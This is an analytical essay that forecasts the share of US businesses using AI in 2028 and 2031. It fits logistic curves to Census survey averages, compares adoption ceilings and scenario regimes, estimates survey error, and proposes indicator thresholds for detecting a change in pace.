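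A single Census survey is too noisy to be the forecast's target. In early 2026 the share fell from 18.9% to 17.5% from one survey to the next, then rose to 18.2% two weeks later. The U.S. Census Bureau divides a yearly sample of about 1.2 million businesses into six panels and contacts one panel every two weeks (*Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*, 2026). Six consecutive surveys cover the whole sample, so this forecast is for six-survey averages centred on the end of August 2028 and August 2031.

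The definition must also specify how to count firms that don't know whether they use AI. According to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*, the share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9% when the bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence" instead, and nobody has established why. The share answering yes fell slightly, but among firms that answered yes or no, it rose from 27.2% to 28.1%. This forecast keeps the "do not know" firms in the total, as the bureau does.

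The survey question could change again. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" has the same legal meaning as AI for now, but the order that introduced the name also calls for a proposed new definition, which only Congress could enact. If the survey adopts a broader or narrower definition, this forecast should lapse, because a jump in the figures might not reflect a change in adoption.

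### The limiting factor

A firm can count as an AI user without reorganising anything, so the delays that slowed the adoption of electric motors are a poor guide to this target. Many of the remaining firms may see no use for AI. In *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2024) found that the most common reason firms gave for not using AI was that it did not apply to their business. According to the U.S. Census Bureau, around 14% of retailers used AI in May 2026, compared with 39.7% of firms in the information sector.

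Hybrid corn is a better comparison, because trials were cheap and adoption stopped well short of 100% where the seed didn't pay.

ITPro's *Large enterprises could be wavering on AI adoption* quotes the bank UBS comparing AI adoption with American e-commerce, which took 24 years to reach 10%. But e-commerce figures usually give the share of retail sales made online, which is closer to a measure of how much firms sell online than of how many do.

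### If the current pace continues

If the share of firms using AI, A, follows a logistic curve with ceiling K, then ln(A / (K − A)) rises by the speed r each year. Two observations of A are therefore enough to calculate r for any chosen ceiling.

From the figures that Kent Applied tabulates, the first six surveys with the broader question average 17.85%, centred on 21 December 2025. The last six before the bureau renamed AI average 23.27%, centred on 30 August 2026. The two dates are 36 weeks apart, or 0.69 years. With a ceiling of 100%, the steps are:

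- **Start:** ln(17.85 / 82.15) = −1.527
- **Latest:** ln(23.27 / 76.73) = −1.193
- **Speed:** (−1.193 + 1.527) / 0.69 = 0.483 a year
- **August 2028:** −1.193 + 2 × 0.483 = −0.227, which corresponds to 100 / (1 + exp(0.227)), or 44%
- **August 2031:** −1.193 + 5 × 0.483 = 1.222, which corresponds to 77%

Other ceilings give different speeds and forecasts.

| Ceiling | Speed (r) | August 2028 | August 2031 |
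|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.65 | 38% | 48% |
| 75% | 0.53 | 42% | 65% |
| 100% | 0.48 | 44% | 77% |

A lower ceiling requires a higher speed to fit the same two observations, so the curves stay close at first. Ceilings of 50% and 100% give forecasts that are 6 percentage points apart after two years but 29 after five.

The forecast also depends on when one makes it. With a ceiling of 100%, rounded figures of 18% for November 2025 and 22% for July 2026 would have given forecasts of 37% for July 2028 and 65% for July 2031. A ceiling of 50% would have given 34% and 45%. Faster growth since July and the use of averages raise the highest five-year forecast by about 12 points.

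Two later surveys provide a small check on the curve. With a ceiling of 100%, the curve gives 24.4% for mid-October 2026, when the survey found 24.2%, and 24.8% for the start of November, when the survey found 25.0%. A ceiling of 50% gives almost the same figures, so the check can't show where adoption will level off.

Surveys that report different levels of AI use show more similar speeds of adoption. If the ceiling is 100%, the Chamber of Commerce's figures imply a speed of 0.34 over the past year, as use rose from 58% to 66%. Use among the Goldman Sachs programme's graduates rose from 77% to 86%, a speed of 0.61. The Census figure of 0.48 is between the two.

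The evidence for a 50% ceiling is mixed. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 50% to 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance used AI around the start of 2026. A national ceiling of 50% would mean that the share of all firms using AI never exceeds the share this group has already reached. That is possible, because most firms are small and many have less use for AI. Executives in the four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues expected use to rise only from 69% to 75% of firms within three years, according to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026). But what executives now think AI is good for may be a poor guide to how many firms will use it in 2031.

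### One percentage point of survey error

If the first average is right but the latest one is a percentage point too high or too low, the forecast with a ceiling of 100% becomes 39% or 50% for 2028, instead of 44%, and 68% or 84% for 2031, instead of 77%. With a ceiling of 50%, the forecast ranges from 35% to 41% for 2028 and from 46% to 49% for 2031. A one-point error therefore changes the 2028 forecast about as much as the choice of ceiling does, but changes the 2031 forecast much less.

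An error that large is unlikely to come from chance alone. A poster for *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports a response rate of around 10%, or about 117,000 businesses across six panels. A simple random sample of that size would have a standard error of about a tenth of a percentage point, though the survey's weighting makes it somewhat larger.

The nine in ten businesses that did not respond are a bigger concern. The U.S. Census Bureau adjusts for differences in response rates by state, sector and size, but firms that are keen on AI may still be more willing to answer than similar firms that are not. If this bias stays constant, it distorts the estimated level of AI use more than its estimated growth.

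The bureau also replaces its sample every year, so the two averages come from different businesses. The share using AI was 21.5% in the last survey of the old sample and 21.8% in the first survey of the new one, which suggests the changeover did not cause a large jump.

### Adding regimes

The calculation so far assumes that conditions stay the same. AI agents could speed up adoption, for example by arriving in software that firms already own. New rules, higher prices or a shortage of computing power could slow it. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that 73% of the small-business owners in the Goldman Sachs survey who used AI used free tools or spent less than $100 a month. The current pace is therefore weak evidence of how many firms would use AI if it cost much more.

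In the example below, agents raise the speed by half, while rules or supply problems halve it. Both changes start immediately, which exaggerates their effect because a real break would probably come later. The probabilities in brackets are illustrative and do not come from data.

| Regime | Ceiling 50% (30%) | Ceiling 75% (40%) | Ceiling 100% (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace continues (50%) | 38% in 2028, 48% in 2031 | 42% in 2028, 65% in 2031 | 44% in 2028, 77% in 2031 |
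| Agents raise the speed (30%) | 43% in 2028, 50% in 2031 | 52% in 2028, 72% in 2031 | 56% in 2028, 92% in 2031 |
| Rules or supply lower it (20%) | 31% in 2028, 41% in 2031 | 32% in 2028, 47% in 2031 | 33% in 2028, 50% in 2031 |

If the regime and the ceiling are independent, the probability of each combination is the product of their probabilities. The old pace with a ceiling of 75%, for instance, has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. Independence is a simplification, because agents good enough to speed up adoption would probably also make AI useful to more firms.

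The weighted average is 42% for 2028 and 62% for 2031. The middle 80% of the distribution runs from 32% to 52% for 2028 and from 47% to 77% for 2031. Allowing for a survey error of about a point widens these ranges to roughly 30% to 55% and 40% to 85%.

No combination gives a result between 50% and 65% in 2031, but only because the example uses three ceilings. A continuous range of ceilings would fill this gap.

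The five-year range is too wide for many decisions. Someone who has to plan around a single figure would do better to forecast only to 2028 and repeat the calculation each year.

### Observations that would show a break

Firms' plans may be the earliest sign of a change. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that at the start of 2025 about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and at the end of June about 9% were using it. The Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, found that expected use began to rise in August 2024, while actual use stayed on its old trend until early 2025.

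A ceiling could appear sooner among large firms than in the national figure because large firms are further along the adoption curve. Extending Willison's six-survey averages for firms with at least 250 employees to October 2027 gives an adoption rate of about 58% if their ceiling is 100% and 48% if it is 50%.

The thresholds below are judgements based on these calculations.

| Observation | Recent value | Threshold | What crossing it would suggest |
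|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all firms using AI, averaged over six surveys | 23.3% in August 2026 | 35% or more, or 29% or less, in August 2027 | A faster or slower regime |
| Expected use in six months minus current use | About 3 points from December 2025 to May 2026 | More than 5 points or less than 1, averaged over six surveys | Adoption is about to speed up or slow down |
| Share of firms with at least 250 employees using AI | 40.7% in October 2026 | Less than 50% in October 2027 | Large firms are levelling off |
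| Share of AI users in the Goldman Sachs survey that use agents | 18% in August 2026 | 35% or more in the next yearly survey | Agents are spreading quickly among small firms |
| Share of businesses in the Ramp index that pay for AI | More than half in September 2026 | A fall of 3 points within six months | Prices, rules or supply problems are reducing paid use |

If the old pace continues, 31% to 33% of firms will use AI in August 2027, depending on the assumed ceiling on adoption. The forecast is 35% to 38% at the faster pace and 27% to 28% at the slower one. A one-point error in the 2026 average could move the old-pace forecast to 30% or 36%, so crossing the first threshold would be stronger evidence of a change in pace if firms' plans had also changed beforehand.

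Each threshold should be compared only with results from the survey it came from. IO+'s *AI is reshaping work, but businesses are slow to adapt* (2026) describes a Deloitte survey in which 40% of organisations let AI act without human approval to some or a moderate extent. Goldman Sachs's survey, in which 18% of AI users use agents, asked different questions of different businesses, so comparing the two figures would misleadingly suggest a sudden break.

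Setting thresholds beforehand also makes it harder to mistake noise for a break in the trend. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart, which Willison later updated, showing AI use among the largest firms falling from about 14% to 12%. Such a small drop in one group over a few weeks would not have crossed any of the thresholds above.

### Are the probabilities just guesses?

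Nobody has observed enough changes of this kind to estimate how often they happen, so the regime probabilities are guesses. Someone could also adjust them to get a preferred answer.

But a forecaster who extends a single curve makes the same guess without stating it. Projecting 77% for 2031 treats it as certain that the old pace will continue and that the ceiling is 100%, a combination with a probability of only 15% in the example.

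Stating the probabilities also lets readers test how much they matter. Raising the chance of the faster regime from 30% to 60%, and reducing the chance of the old pace to 20%, raises the average forecast by only about 3 percentage points for 2028 and 2 for 2031. Raising the chance of a 50% ceiling from 30% to 60%, with the rest divided equally between the other two ceilings, lowers the 2031 average by about 6 points. Better evidence on the ceiling would therefore improve the five-year forecast more than further argument about the regimes. Readers who reject all the probabilities can still use the individual results, which range from 31% to 56% for 2028 and from 41% to 92% for 2031.

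These ranges do not cover regimes that nobody thought to include. Expressing a guess as a number also does not make it more reliable, so a forecast should not present an average of 62% as more precise than the guesses behind it.

New data can gradually correct a poor initial guess about how likely each regime is. Suppose 36% of firms use AI in August 2027, and the forecasts were about 32% for the old pace, 37% for the faster regime and 28% for the slower one, each with a standard deviation of 2 points. Someone who gave the faster regime a 30% chance, as in the example, should raise it to about 80%. Someone who gave it only 10%, and the old pace 70%, should raise it to about 48%.
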